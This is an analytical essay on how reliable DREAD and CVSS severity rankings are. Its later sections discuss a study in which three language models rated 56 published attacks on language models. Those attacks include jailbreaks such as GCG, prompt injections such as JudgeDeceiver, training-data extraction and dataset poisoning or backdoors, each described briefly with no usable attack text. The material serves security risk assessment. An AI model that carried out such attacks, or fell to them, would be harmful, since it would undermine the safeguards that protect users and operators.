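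In all four, the scores differ by half a point, the smallest difference possible on the education study's scale. For these eight attacks, moderate changes in the weights can reorder attacks with close scores but can't move an attack past one that scores well above it. This is much more encouraging than nine dominated pairs out of 28, but it depends entirely on the team's decision to limit the weights.

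Another option is to sample the weights. A program draws thousands of random sets of weights, recalculates the scores for each, and records how often every pair keeps its order. For a single pair, this frequency can be calculated exactly. If every way of dividing the total weight among the five factors is equally likely, attribute inference scores higher than model theft 78 percent of the time, the dataset backdoor does so 61 percent of the time, and the multi-step jailbreak always does.

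These percentages help find fragile comparisons, but they are not the probability that a ranking is correct. They depend on which weights the program can draw, and many of the random sets would give damage almost no weight.

Researchers have run similar tests on the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines measures of health, education and income into one score for each country. In *Composite Indices, Alternative Weights, and Comparison Robustness*, Seth and McGillivray (2016) examined countries' improvements on the index between 1980 and 2013 and found that more than two thirds were not robust to the alternative weights they selected. The index uses national statistics rather than raters' judgments, so DREAD rankings would still be sensitive to the choice of weights even if security raters agreed perfectly.

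### Multiplying damage by likelihood

DREAD averages factors that many risk methods would multiply. An attack that would be disastrous for everyone but is impossible to carry out could be rated 10, 0, 0, 10 and 0. Its mean is 4.0, and its total of 20 puts it in EC-Council's Medium band. Multiplying damage by likelihood would give it a score of zero.

Recent work on language models often treats likelihood and damage separately. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) defines the risk of an attack using its probability of success and the damage it could do. It applies weights only when adding up the risks of several attacks, and these weights can reflect how often attackers use each one.

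In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) assess a healthcare assistant by mapping the steps an attacker would take toward a goal, such as leaking patient records. They use the exploitability part of CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities, to estimate how feasible each path is, and the goal determines the impact. They considered DREAD easier to apply but rejected it because it lacks standardized scoring and analysts rarely connect it to known vulnerabilities.

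DREAD has no rating for likelihood, but the average of reproducibility, exploitability and discoverability can serve as a rough substitute. The table compares the ordinary mean with two products. One multiplies this average by damage alone, and the other by the average of damage and affected users.

| Attack | DREAD mean | Damage × ease | Damage and affected users × ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step jailbreak | 9.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
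| Direct injection | 9.0 | 50.0 | 75.0 |
| Attribute inference | 8.5 | 25.0 | 62.5 |
| Training-data extraction | 8.5 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| Indirect prompting | 8.0 | 56.3 | 65.6 |
| Dataset backdoor | 7.5 | 45.8 | 45.8 |
| Model theft | 7.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Token-level jailbreak | 5.5 | 25.0 | 31.3 |

When damage alone represents the harm, attribute inference falls from joint third to joint last, and model theft ties with direct injection, which the study rates as Critical. Including affected users moves attribute inference back above model theft. Model theft ranks above the dataset backdoor under either product, but below it under the mean. The order produced by multiplying therefore still depends on what someone decides to count as harm.

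Multiplying ratings also requires a scale with a true zero, as Wheeler points out, and a damage rating of 10 doesn't mean four times the harm of a 2.5. Krisper accepts the formula when the inputs are real quantities. If an attack works once in fifty attempts and costs $100,000 when it does, the expected loss is $2,000 per attempt. An attack that works half the time and costs $1,000 has an expected loss of $500. These two figures can be meaningfully compared, unlike products of ratings, but such figures are hard to obtain, especially for damage such as lost trust in a university.

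### Cut-offs

A team that uses scores to decide what to fix usually chooses a cut-off. Shostack + Friends Blog's *The DREAD Pirates* gives the example of a team that fixes everything above 6.5. A flaw rated 7, 7, 6, 6 and 6 has a mean of 6.4, so the team does not fix it. If one rater changes a single 6 to a 7, the mean rises to 6.6 and the team has to fix it. A cut-off of 6.5 falls in the middle of the scale, where, the post argues, raters are least consistent and it is hard to say what separates a 6 from a 7.

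The education study has larger steps, so one change can move a score by half a point. Its High band starts at 7.0 and its Critical band at 9.0. Of the fifty attacks, 29 would change bands if one of their five ratings moved one step in the right direction. These include all four Critical attacks and the ten that score 8.5. The list of Critical attacks could therefore change completely even if the order of the attacks hardly changed.

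Discoverability makes this worse, since publication can change it overnight. In an example from Shostack + Friends Blog, it goes from 1 on Monday to 10 on Tuesday. That raises the mean by 1.8, for instance from 5.5 to 7.3. Microsoft's teams ended up with one ranking for flaws they found themselves and another for flaws that outsiders reported, and the two repeatedly conflicted. According to the post, this led the company to replace DREAD with a bug bar, a table that assigns a fixed severity to each type of bug.

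A cut-off on severity also does not account for how much work a repair takes. According to the post, some flaws are so easy to fix that arguing about their scores is pointless, while a flaw in a key feature may stay unfixed even with a 10. A team might reasonably fix a flaw scored 6.4 that takes five minutes before one scored 6.6 that takes a month.

### Adding or removing a threat

In decision theory, "rank reversal" usually has a narrower meaning: two options change places because someone adds or removes a third, although nobody has changed their opinion of the first two. The standard example comes from the Analytic Hierarchy Process, in which people compare options on several criteria and convert the results into shares. Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, showed that adding a copy of one option could reverse the order of others.

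Shin, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *A Critical Review of Popular Multi-Criteria Decision Making Methodlogies*, give an example with three equally important criteria. Option A has values of 1, 9 and 8, option B has 9, 1 and 9, and option C has 1 on all three. The method divides each value by the total for its criterion, so A's values become 1/11, 9/11 and 8/18. Averaging the shares gives B 0.47 and A 0.45.

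Adding an exact copy of B raises the totals to 20, 12 and 27. B is strongest on the first and third criteria, where its shares shrink because the copy takes an equal share. A is strongest on the second, where the total barely changes. A therefore moves ahead of B, 0.37 to 0.29, although neither's values have changed.

Thomas Saaty, who devised the method, defended some of these reversals by arguing that an option's value can depend on what else is available. His argument is reasonable for someone choosing a hat, who may like a design less after seeing several copies of it. It is much less convincing for security threats, because adding another jailbreak to the list does not reduce the harm done by a stolen model.

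With fixed weights, adding or removing a threat can't reverse the DREAD ranking of two others, because the gap between their means depends only on their own ratings and the weights. This no longer holds if the ratings or weights depend on the rest of the list. Shin and colleagues show that an ordinary weighted sum can reverse ranks when a method first rescales each criterion so that the lowest value present becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

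The same reversal happens with the education study's ratings. After each factor is rescaled, dataset poisoning scores 0.733 and denial of service 0.700. Attribute inference is the only attack with a damage rating of 2.5, so deleting it makes 5 the new minimum. The rescaled damage rating of dataset poisoning then falls from 0.333 to 0, and its score drops to 0.667. Denial of service stays at 0.700 and moves ahead. With the original ratings, the scores are 8.0 and 8.5 whether or not attribute inference is on the list.

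A team can avoid the problem by rescaling with the lowest and highest ratings the scale allows, rather than those in the table. Raters can do something similar in their heads, which is harder to prevent. A rater who has given an attack a 10 for damage may lower it to an 8 after seeing a far more destructive one. Krisper notes that people's judgments change with how the question is presented and what they have just seen. If the rater lowers only some of the earlier ratings, adding the new attack can reverse the order of the old ones even though the formula stays the same.

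## How far people agree when they rate severity

Even a fixed formula gives an unstable ranking if people enter different ratings. Adam Shostack saw this problem at Microsoft. His main complaint, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, is that raters are inconsistent in the middle of the scale, where a cut-off such as 6.5 falls.

He also says that people tend to underestimate how easily outsiders could discover flaws in their own product. This bias can change the ranking when the list also includes flaws in a supplier's software. The team sees those flaws more as an outsider would, so the bias lowers only some of the scores.

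In his 2008 paper, Shostack blamed missing definitions. He wrote that DREAD seemed to "add numbers without defining their scales", which could make a risk assessment look like the output of an algorithm when it was a matter of judgment. He said in a forum reply that December that there had been "lots of arguments around DREAD", a remark quoted in EC-Council's *What Is the DREAD Model?*, but in a later blog post he allowed that DREAD may have reduced arguments about bugs. These accounts are based on his experience of seeing the method in use, and they don't include how many people rated the same threat or how far apart their scores were.

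Adrian Sanabria reported a better experience on a security mailing list in 2019, writing that his company's penetration testers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, found DREAD scoring clear and consistent. Shostack (2019), in *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, replied that anyone getting consistent scores was not using DREAD as the original book described it. He argued that they must have added something, perhaps only examples of what counts as a 7 or a 3. His criticism is hard to disprove because he treats any team that reports consistency as using a different method. But researchers could test his suggestion that the agreement comes from added examples rather than from DREAD's five factors.

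### LeBlanc's reply

David LeBlanc answered DREAD's critics in an August 2007 post on a Microsoft blog, a year before Shostack's paper. He agreed with them about the middle of the scale, where he had no idea what separated a discoverability of 6 from a 7. He therefore cut the scale to low, medium and high, levels he thought people could tell apart fairly easily.

He also had his own objection to the average. A well-known nuisance such as pop-up windows might rate 1 for damage and 10 for everything else, which averages 8.2. A flaw that would cause the "heat death of the universe" but is hard to find might get the same average, with 1 for discoverability and 10 for everything else.

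His replacement starts with the damage rating, counting low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3. It adds 2 if the ratings for reliability and affected users total 5 or 6, 1 if they total 4, and nothing if they total less. This gives a severity from 1 to 5. Exploitability and discoverability then raise the repair priority by 4 points if both are high, 3 if one is high and the other medium, 2 if one is high and the other low, and 1 if both are medium.

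The nuisance now has a severity of 3 and the catastrophe 5, which is a clear improvement. But their priorities still tie at 7 out of 9, because the nuisance gets the full boost of 4 and the catastrophe gets only 2.

With fewer levels, each disagreement also changes the score more. On the original scale, a one-point difference over damage moves the average by 0.2. On LeBlanc's, a one-level difference over damage always moves the severity by a full level out of five. His method therefore improves agreement only if people disagree much less often with three levels than with ten. He checked the possible combinations in a spreadsheet and had to work hard to find results that made no sense, but this check doesn't show whether two people would choose the same ratings. He warned readers that Microsoft was hardly using the system.

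LeBlanc defended DREAD differently in another Microsoft post that month, *dread and the phb* (short for "pointy-haired boss"). A reader had complained that DREAD did not help in talking to managers. LeBlanc replied that it was meant to help engineers discuss a flaw, and that managers needed a paragraph on the result instead of a score that took an hour to explain. By this reasoning, an argument over whether damage is a 6 or an 8 can be useful because it brings out what each person knows. This is a good defense of DREAD as a way to structure a meeting, but it doesn't help someone who reads a published table of scores and never heard the discussion.

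### The missing DREAD study

There seems to be no controlled study of how far people agree when they rate the same threats with DREAD. The closest is a small test in *QuantTM* (2024), a paper on estimating what threats would cost a business. The researchers gave one expert material on DREAD and answered questions about the method. The expert struggled to choose single numbers and gave ranges, so the researchers added up the low ends and the high ends separately.

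Almost all the threats received the same severity label. The exception was a distributed denial-of-service attack, which floods a service with traffic from many machines. It received a critical rating, which the researchers' own cost analysis did not support. One expert's ratings can't show how far two experts would differ, but the ranges show how uncertain one expert can be. If each of the five ranges spans two points, the total spans ten, so a total between 35 and 45, for example, could be either High or Critical in EC-Council's bands.

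There is much more evidence about CVSS. In version 3.1, a rater answers eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and how badly it exposes data. A formula turns the answers into a base score from 0 to 10. DREAD likewise combines people's judgments of several properties into one number.

CVSS raters have more help than DREAD raters. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, publishes a specification, a user guide and 29 worked examples, and most CVSS questions have only two or three possible answers. If experienced people disagree even with this help, DREAD raters choosing between a 6 and a 7 probably disagree too.

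Agreement measured on CVSS scores can't be used as a figure for DREAD. The CVSS base score doesn't cover discoverability or the share of users affected, which are two of DREAD's most disputed factors. One changed answer can also move a CVSS score by a whole point, while DREAD averages its factors, which dilutes a disagreement over any one of them.

### Four measures of agreement

Researchers measure agreement in several ways, and the measures can give opposite results. Suppose Eva scores four threats 9, 8, 6 and 5. Farid scores them 7, 6, 4 and 3, each two points lower than Eva's score, so he ranks the threats in the same order but matches none of her scores. Grace scores them 8, 9, 6 and 5, so she matches Eva's scores on two threats but reverses the order of the top two.

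| Measure | Eva and Farid | Eva and Grace |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% | 50% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Intraclass correlation (absolute agreement) | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Intraclass correlation (consistency) | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Kendall's W | 1.00 | 0.90 |

**Percent agreement** is the share of threats to which both raters give the same score. It does not correct for agreement by chance, so two people who answered yes-or-no questions by tossing coins would still agree about 50% of the time.

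**Krippendorff's alpha** allows for luck by comparing the disagreement over each threat with the disagreement between scores picked at random from the whole set:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

For numerical scores, disagreement is measured as the squared difference between two scores. Eva's and Farid's scores always differ by 2, so their observed disagreement is 4. The average squared difference across all pairs of their eight scores is 8, so alpha is 1 − 4/8 = 0.50. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance.

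The **intraclass correlation** is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the threats. For Eva and Farid, the estimated variance is 3.33 between threats and 2 between raters, so the share is 3.33 ÷ 5.33, or 0.63. A second version measures consistency, ignoring any constant difference between raters, and gives Eva and Farid a perfect 1.

Of the four measures, Kendall's W is the most relevant to the order of the threats. The consistency version of the intraclass correlation also helps, because it shows whether the gaps between threats stay similar. Alpha and the absolute version give Eva and Farid a lower result because of a difference that doesn't affect the order. Those two measures matter when a team uses a cut-off. With a cut-off of 6.5, Eva would fix two threats and Farid only one.

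W has weaknesses too. Eva and Grace disagree about which threat to fix first, yet they get 0.90, the same as if they had swapped only the bottom two. Chance also produces a higher W when there are fewer raters. If *m* raters rank at random, W averages 1/*m*, which is 0.5 for two raters and 0.33 for three.

This makes fixed labels for W misleading. *A Digital Game Maturity Model (DGMM)* (2017), a paper on assessing how companies develop games, treats a W of 0.44 to 0.62 as moderate agreement, using cut-offs from a different statistic, kappa. But with two raters, a W of 0.5 means that their rankings are uncorrelated.

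### How CVSS users answered the same questions

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users with an average of 6.5 years' experience using it. The researchers chose eight common flaws, and each person scored four of them. The study focused on three questions that experienced users had found troublesome, so its results probably overstate disagreement across CVSS as a whole.

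| Question | Flaw | Approximate answers | Finn's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | PDF flaw in Google Chrome | Network 70%, local 30% | 0.33 |
| Where can the attacker be? | PDF flaw in Adobe Acrobat | Local 60%, network 40% | 0.21 |
| Where can the attacker be? | Interception of banking-app traffic | Network 60%, adjacent network 30% | 0.75 |
| Must a victim do something? | Reflected cross-site scripting | Yes 76% | 0.25 |
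| Must a victim do something? | Stored cross-site scripting | Yes 58% | 0.02 |
| Does the impact reach beyond the component's security scope? | Five different flaws | No 60%, yes 40% | 0.04–0.08 |

Finn's coefficient compares the spread of the answers with the spread that random answering would produce. A 60–40 split on a yes-or-no question is nearly as spread out as a 50–50 split, so it scores only about 0.04, even though two people picked at random would agree 52 percent of the time. The banking-app result is much higher because "network" and "adjacent network" are next to each other on the scale, so choosing between them counts as a small disagreement.

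Participants split almost the same way on the question about scope for all five flaws. One participant wrote that asking 10 people for their opinion gets you "10 coin tosses."

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser. In the reflected kind, the victim has to follow a specially crafted link, while in the stored kind, the code is already on the site and runs for anyone who opens the page. FIRST's examples count opening the page as an action by the victim, but many participants did not.

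That difference can reverse a ranking. With the official answers, the reflected flaw in the survey scores 6.1 and the stored one 5.4. If a rater accepts all of those answers but decides that the stored attack needs no action by the victim, the CVSS formula gives the stored flaw 6.4, which ranks it above the reflected one.

The official answers for the two PDF flaws differ only in where the attacker can be, so Chrome scores 8.8 and Acrobat 7.8. A rater who chooses the same location for both gives them equal scores. If people's answers about the two flaws were independent, about 42 percent would score Chrome higher, 46 percent would score them equally and 12 percent would score Acrobat higher. The real share of ties is probably higher, because someone who thinks one PDF attack comes over the network is likely to think the same of the other.

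### The same people nine months later

Wunder and colleagues also asked participants to score some of the flaws again after nine months. The 59 who replied each scored two flaws from the first survey, mixed with two that were new to them. Sixty-eight percent put a repeated flaw in a different severity band than before.

The figure for individual ratings is lower, at 43 percent, with 51 of the 118 repeated ratings changing band. Of these, 27 moved higher and 24 lower, so people had not simply become stricter. The least stable case was a missing browser protection called the HTTPOnly flag, which 15 of 27 people moved to another band. The missing flag can make another attack easier but does no damage alone, and some participants thought CVSS should not score it.

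Having one person score every threat doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. It may work if they score the whole list in one afternoon, because they can remember earlier decisions and compare threats directly. If they score half the list now and the other half next year, the two halves may not be comparable.

### What expertise changes

In an earlier survey that Wunder and colleagues describe, Hannes Holm and Khalid Khan Afridi had 384 people score vulnerabilities with version 2 of CVSS. Each person received the same three vulnerabilities and seven random ones. In 38 percent of the evaluations, the severity differed from the one in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. This measures accuracy against an official score rather than agreement between raters, since two people can differ from the database in the same way and still agree with each other.

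Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments*, also measured accuracy, by checking participants' answers against those of the group that designs CVSS. They left out the scope metric because even that group disputed how to answer it. They compared 35 computer-science students without security training, 19 students with three to four years of it, and 19 security professionals. After the same introductory seminar, everyone had 90 minutes to score 30 flaws from short written descriptions.

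The results in Allodi (2020) cover 1,924 valid assessments. On the three questions about harm to data and services, the odds of error were less than half as high for students with security training as for students without it. The professionals did about as well as the security students on most questions. They were clearly better only at judging whether an attack requires the victim to do something, where practical experience with warnings and dialog boxes may have helped.

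Most errors were only one step on the answer scale, and the final severity scores were generally close to the official ones. This suggests the ratings are good enough for a rough score but less reliable for ranking, since a one-step error was enough to reverse the order of the two cross-site scripting flaws.

One student without security training reported being confident but got every answer wrong when assessing a flaw in Microsoft's fax software. Overall, students without security training were confident in 26 percent of their assessments, compared with about half for the other two groups.

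Wunder and colleagues found no effect from years of CVSS use, but everyone in their later survey already used CVSS at work. Allodi's study included complete beginners, so both results can be right. Learning the basics of security seems to help a lot, and further years of practice much less.

### Higher agreement on threats to AI agents

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that make payments, found much closer agreement. Eight people from universities and industry rated 25 threats using the Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System, which combines CVSS questions with ten factors for AI agents. Each person rated the same five threats and one of two batches of ten, giving 120 sets of ratings, from which the researchers calculated the scores and severity bands.

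Pairs of raters agreed on the severity band 92 percent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98. Gwet's AC2 was 0.98 for the same ratings. It is less sensitive to most threats being in the same band, and the version used here gave substantial credit for ratings that nearly matched. The wide interval for alpha is a good reason not to rely on the 0.98 alone.

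The better result may be partly due to the raters' practice on two examples and to the questionnaire, which told them which system design to assume for each threat. The bands may also have made agreement easier. Only eight of the 48 threats in the full catalogue reach High under any design, so many of the others can share a band. There was no comparison group with no practice or less context, so we can't tell how much each of these helped.

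The study also doesn't test the order of threats within a band. Two raters could place the same ten threats in Medium and rank them in opposite orders, and all three measures would still show perfect agreement. Aviv and colleagues were checking whether other experts would reproduce the original bands, and the experts did so in 111 of the 120 cases.

### Facts, definitions and values

Some disagreements are about facts. A rater who knows that a server holds medical records will see more harm in a break-in than one who thinks it holds test data. Participants in the survey by Wunder and colleagues commented on missing context 67 times for the three questions about harm, but only three times for the question about a victim's actions. More information about the system can settle this kind of disagreement, and so can knowledge of how attacks work. In the study by Allodi's team, such knowledge was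 associated with fewer errors about the attacker's location and the attack's complexity.

Some disagreements about severity are about definitions. CVSS scores include a rating for harm to "availability", which officially means the performance and operation of the affected component. Of the 196 people in the survey, 112 thought it also included the availability of data, and 74 chose the official meaning. Two people could therefore agree on what happened when an attacker deleted a customer database and still rate the harm to availability differently.

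People who agree on the facts and the definitions can still disagree about values. Shostack asks whether a flaw that lets an attacker run code matters less in Flight Simulator than in Word, because fewer people use it. Someone responsible for all of Microsoft's products might say yes, while the Flight Simulator team has good reason to fix it anyway. More facts about the flaw won't settle whose point of view the score should reflect.

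Scores can hide disagreements about values. One participant in the CVSS survey wanted a weakness to score low, so they chose "physical" as the attacker's location. A later reader would see a factual claim that the attacker has to touch the device, but the answer reflected the rater's view of how much the weakness mattered.

Repeated ratings can help show whether raters disagree because they apply different standards or because they are careless. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health on a five-point scale. One expert gave 170 responses a 4 for boundaries and ethical disclaimers, and another gave 163 of those same responses a 2. Random mistakes would not produce such a regular gap, so the second expert was applying a stricter standard.

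Across all the criteria, however, the gap was less regular. The more lenient expert scored higher in 52 percent of comparisons, lower in 15 percent and the same in the rest, which is uneven enough to change rankings. The third expert's ratings for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.05 for the strict expert, which suggests that the third expert largely based both ratings on one overall impression. If a DREAD rater worked this way, the scores for all five factors would mostly reflect a single judgment.

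Training has the clearest effect on disagreements about definitions. In the survey of CVSS users, the strongest predictor of accuracy was how many of seven questions about the official rules people answered correctly. People who consulted the documentation while scoring also did better. This is partly circular, because the researchers took the correct answers from the same documentation, but raters need shared rules to agree. About 30 percent of participants had never read the documentation. FIRST's own courses had no detectable effect, but only 11 people had taken the version 3.1 course and 13 the version 3.0 course, too few to judge either one well.

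The comparison between the two groups of students suggests that security education also reduces factual errors. But such education doesn't settle whether exposing one person's medical history is worse than stopping a thousand people from working for an hour. An organisation can choose an answer and teach it to its raters, or build it into a bug bar, which should make its own rankings more consistent. Another organisation can make the opposite choice and train its raters just as well.

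## Fifty-six attacks scored by three language models

People did the rating in all the studies described so far, but Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, used three language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B and the AI search service Perplexity. The models scored 56 published attacks on language models under DREAD, CVSS, the OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC. IEEE Access published a version the next year, Bahar and Wazan (2025), and its abstract describes the same design and main result. The 2024 version has an appendix with every model's ratings for every attack, so readers can recalculate the rankings for each model.

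### How the models scored the attacks

The attacks fall into seven classes of eight. Two of the classes are white-box jailbreaks (the attacker can see the model's weights) and black-box jailbreaks (the attacker can only send prompts and read the replies). The others are prompt injection, evasion (altering a text so that a model misclassifies it), model extraction, model inference (working out whether a particular text was in the training data) and poisoning (planting bad data or hidden triggers). The "model extraction" class is really training-data extraction, since seven of its attacks recover training data or personal details. The eighth recovers users' prompts.

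Each model rated all five DREAD factors on a scale from 1 (low) to 10 (high), with no descriptions for the scores in between. For each factor, Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged the three ratings and rounded the result to a whole number. The composite score is the mean of the five rounded numbers. Scores from 4 to below 7 are Medium, and scores of 7 or more are High. The researchers also read the models' reasoning and questioned it when they thought a model had misunderstood something.

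The researchers used language models because they thought experts might need "months or even years" to score so many attacks. That estimate seems too pessimistic. In the experiment by Allodi's team, people scored 30 flaws with CVSS in 90 minutes, although they worked from short descriptions rather than research papers.

As a check, the models also scored nine ordinary software vulnerabilities that already had official scores. Their combined CVSS answers matched the official ones on every question for seven of the nine, but their SSVC answers matched completely for only one. The vulnerabilities date from 2014 to 2019, so the models may have seen the official CVSS scores in training. The check didn't cover DREAD or include any attacks on language models.

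### Low variation and what it means

Mansour Bahar and Wazan found that the ratings hardly varied from one attack to the next. For damage, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was below 10 percent in five of the seven classes, and most ratings were 7, 8 or 9. Most discoverability ratings were 5 or 6. Under CVSS, 55 of the 56 attacks had "network" as the attacker's location. They concluded that existing metrics are inadequate for attacks on language models and that the field needs new ones.

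Low variation alone doesn't support the conclusion, because the attacks may really be similar. For example, nearly all of them reach the model over a network, so the CVSS answers about location are correct even though they are useless for ranking the attacks.

The coefficient also depends on where the scale starts. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 have a coefficient of about 10 percent. If the scale ran the other way, with 1 as the most severe, the same three judgments would be 4, 3 and 2, and the coefficient would be about 27 percent. The largest coefficient that the paper reports for any OWASP factor, 82.67 percent, is for the availability ratings of evasion attacks. Those ratings are two 0s and six 1s on a ten-point scale. (The correct figure is about 58 percent, which is still very high for a difference of one point.)

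A high coefficient wouldn't show that a metric is valid, either. Ratings picked at random from 1 to 10 have a coefficient of about 52 percent, far above that of any DREAD factor in the study. To test whether a metric is valid, researchers would have to compare its scores with something outside it, such as the harm the attacks caused.

One of the DREAD figures is also wrong. Mansour Bahar and Wazan report a coefficient of variation of 21.06 percent for the reproducibility of prompt injections, the highest in their DREAD results, and use it to argue that reproducibility separates attacks better than the other factors. The eight ratings are 9, 8, 9, 8, 9, 8, 6 and 6. Their mean is 7.88 and their standard deviation is 1.17, which gives a coefficient of about 15 percent. The paper gives the standard deviation as 1.66, probably because someone dropped a digit from 1.166. After the correction, reproducibility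 is still the most variable factor for prompt injections, but by a much smaller margin.

Low variation does matter for the stability of a ranking, since even small disagreements can reverse scores that are close together.

### Each model ranks the classes differently

The table gives each model's average composite score for each class. The figures come from adding up the five factor ratings again, because eight of the 168 totals in the appendix are wrong. (One of Llama's damage ratings is missing, but the printed total implies that it was 9.)

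| Class | GPT-4o | Llama | Perplexity | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box jailbreak | 6.93 | 7.60 | 7.18 | 7.23 |
| Prompt injection | 7.33 | 7.48 | 6.78 | 7.19 |
| Poisoning | 6.78 | 7.15 | 7.53 | 7.15 |
| Training-data extraction | 6.80 | 7.15 | 7.00 | 6.98 |
| Evasion | 6.65 | 7.25 | 7.00 | 6.97 |
| Model inference | 6.80 | 7.10 | 6.73 | 6.88 |
| White-box jailbreak | 6.53 | 6.68 | 7.23 | 6.81 |

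Among prompt injection and the two kinds of jailbreak, GPT-4o ranks prompt injection first, Llama ranks it second and Perplexity ranks it last. White-box jailbreaks come last for GPT-4o and Llama but first for Perplexity. When training-data extraction is added, all three models rank it third of the four, but they still disagree about the other three. Across all seven classes, Kendall's W is about 0.35. Three raters ranking at random would average 0.33, so the models' rankings agree no better than chance.

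The averages in the last column of the table don't show how much the three models disagree. The averages range from about 6.8 to 7.2 across classes, a spread of roughly 0.4. For prompt injection and both kinds of jailbreak, the highest and lowest model scores differ by about 0.7 on the same eight attacks. The gap is 0.75 for poisoning, and it is smaller than the spread between classes only for extraction and inference. The averages rank black-box jailbreaks above white-box ones, but Perplexity's ratings alone give the opposite order.

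The rankings differ because the gaps between the models' scores vary by attack class. Llama's ratings are about 0.4 higher than GPT-4o's on average, which by itself wouldn't change the order. Perplexity, however, rates some classes higher than GPT-4o does and others lower. GPT-4o scores prompt injection 0.80 above white-box jailbreaks. Perplexity scores prompt injection 0.55 lower than GPT-4o does and white-box jailbreaks 0.70 higher, which puts white-box jailbreaks ahead by 0.45.

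Severity bands don't remove the disagreement between models, because the boundary between Medium and High is at 7, in the middle of these averages. Prompt injection as a class is High for GPT-4o and Llama and Medium for Perplexity. For 32 of the 56 individual attacks, at least one model's total is Medium and at least one is High.

The class averages also depend on which eight attacks represent each class. The white-box jailbreaks' average scores range from 5.8 to 7.6. Replacing the lowest-scoring one with an attack that scored as high as the highest would raise the class average by more than 0.2, about half the difference between the averages of the first and last classes. Mansour Bahar and Wazan chose recent or practically demonstrated attacks rather than a random sample, so there is little reason to think that a different eight would give the same order.

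### Better agreement within a class

The models agree much more when they rank attacks of the same kind. Kendall's W is about 0.75 for white-box jailbreaks, 0.69 for black-box jailbreaks, 0.79 for prompt injections and 0.72 for training-data extraction. For the other three classes it is between 0.67 and 0.83. These figures are well above the 0.33 expected by chance, so the models are responding to real differences in the attack descriptions, or at least to the same features of them.

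In the extraction class, for example, all three models rank an attack that leaks personal information first. Their rankings differ more for *Scalable Extraction*, which recovers training data from commercial models. It ranks last in Llama's scores, at 5.4, and fourth in Perplexity's, at 7.0.

Even within a class, the scores themselves can be far apart. The highest and lowest totals for the same attack differ by almost one point on average. The largest gap is for JudgeDeceiver, a prompt injection that gets a model acting as a judge to pick the attacker's answer. GPT-4o scored it 6.6, Llama 7.4 and Perplexity 5.2. Nearly all of the three models' other scores for prompt injections are higher than their scores for JudgeDeceiver, so the disagreement barely affects W.

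It isn't clear why agreement is so much lower between classes. A model can compare eight similar attacks directly, but comparing a jailbreak with a poisoned dataset requires weighing different kinds of harm, which may make the scores less consistent. A model's scoring may also shift from one conversation to the next. Mansour Bahar and Wazan saw something similar when Perplexity's assessment of the harm to confidentiality changed between the CVSS and OWASP assessments of the same jailbreaks.

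The attack that leaks personal information appears twice in the study by accident, in the extraction class and the inference class, with the same description. Its DREAD ratings are the same both times, but its OWASP ratings differ. Llama's rating for financial damage is 6 in one class and 9 in the other, and its rating for breaking legal rules is 5 in one and 9 in the other. Llama's score, calculated from the factor ratings, rises from 3.5 to 4.5, and the combined result moves from High to Critical. The two entries may represent different versions of the attack, but their descriptions don't explain a four-point change.

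### Corrections from the researchers

The appendix lists the models' revised ratings. GPT-4o initially gave a discoverability of 8 to GCG, a white-box jailbreak that adds a computer-generated string of characters to a prompt, while the other two models gave it 6. GPT-4o had taken discoverability to mean how aware researchers were of the threat. When Mansour Bahar and Wazan explained that they meant how easily someone could discover the threat, GPT-4o lowered its rating to 5.

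That correction, from 8 to 5, lowers GPT-4o's composite score for GCG from 7.6 to 7.0 and moves the attack from first to third among the white-box jailbreaks GPT-4o scored. The 0.6-point drop is larger than the spread between the seven class averages.

GPT-4o's first reading was defensible. Meier and colleagues rated discoverability partly by whether published information explains the attack, and Mansour Bahar and Wazan define it only as "How easy is it to discover the vulnerability". If all three models had used the awareness reading for every attack, the order would probably have changed little, because all the attacks come from published papers. The reading changes the order when a rater applies it to only some attacks.

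Some of the other interventions were closer to suggesting an answer. GPT-4o had rated white-box jailbreaks as harming only confidentiality under CVSS. The researchers asked whether the attacks also targeted integrity, "given that they involve manipulation of gradients and embeddings", and GPT-4o changed its answer to agree with the other two models. After the researchers explained the question about whether a victim has to do something, Llama changed its answer too, also matching the other models. That change was correct, since this CVSS metric covers actions by people other than the attacker.

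Correcting a misreading makes a rating more accurate, but it also makes the raters less independent. If the errors of *m* raters have an average correlation of *ρ*, averaging their ratings reduces random error only as much as this number of independent raters would:

*m* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Three raters with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as 1.5 independent ones. The correlation in this study is unknown. Models trained on much of the same text probably share some errors, and corrections from the same two people add to this. The values of W within classes therefore measure agreement after these corrections, and the models' first answers may have agreed less.

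The researchers also intervened to make ratings differ. When GPT-4o gave the first two white-box jailbreaks identical OWASP ratings, they asked it for "objective and distinct evaluations", and it changed three ratings by one point each. This is a strange request in a study that measures how much ratings vary, because it produces variation whether or not the attacks differ. The study still found low variation, so that finding is probably sound, but the order of those two attacks is less reliable.

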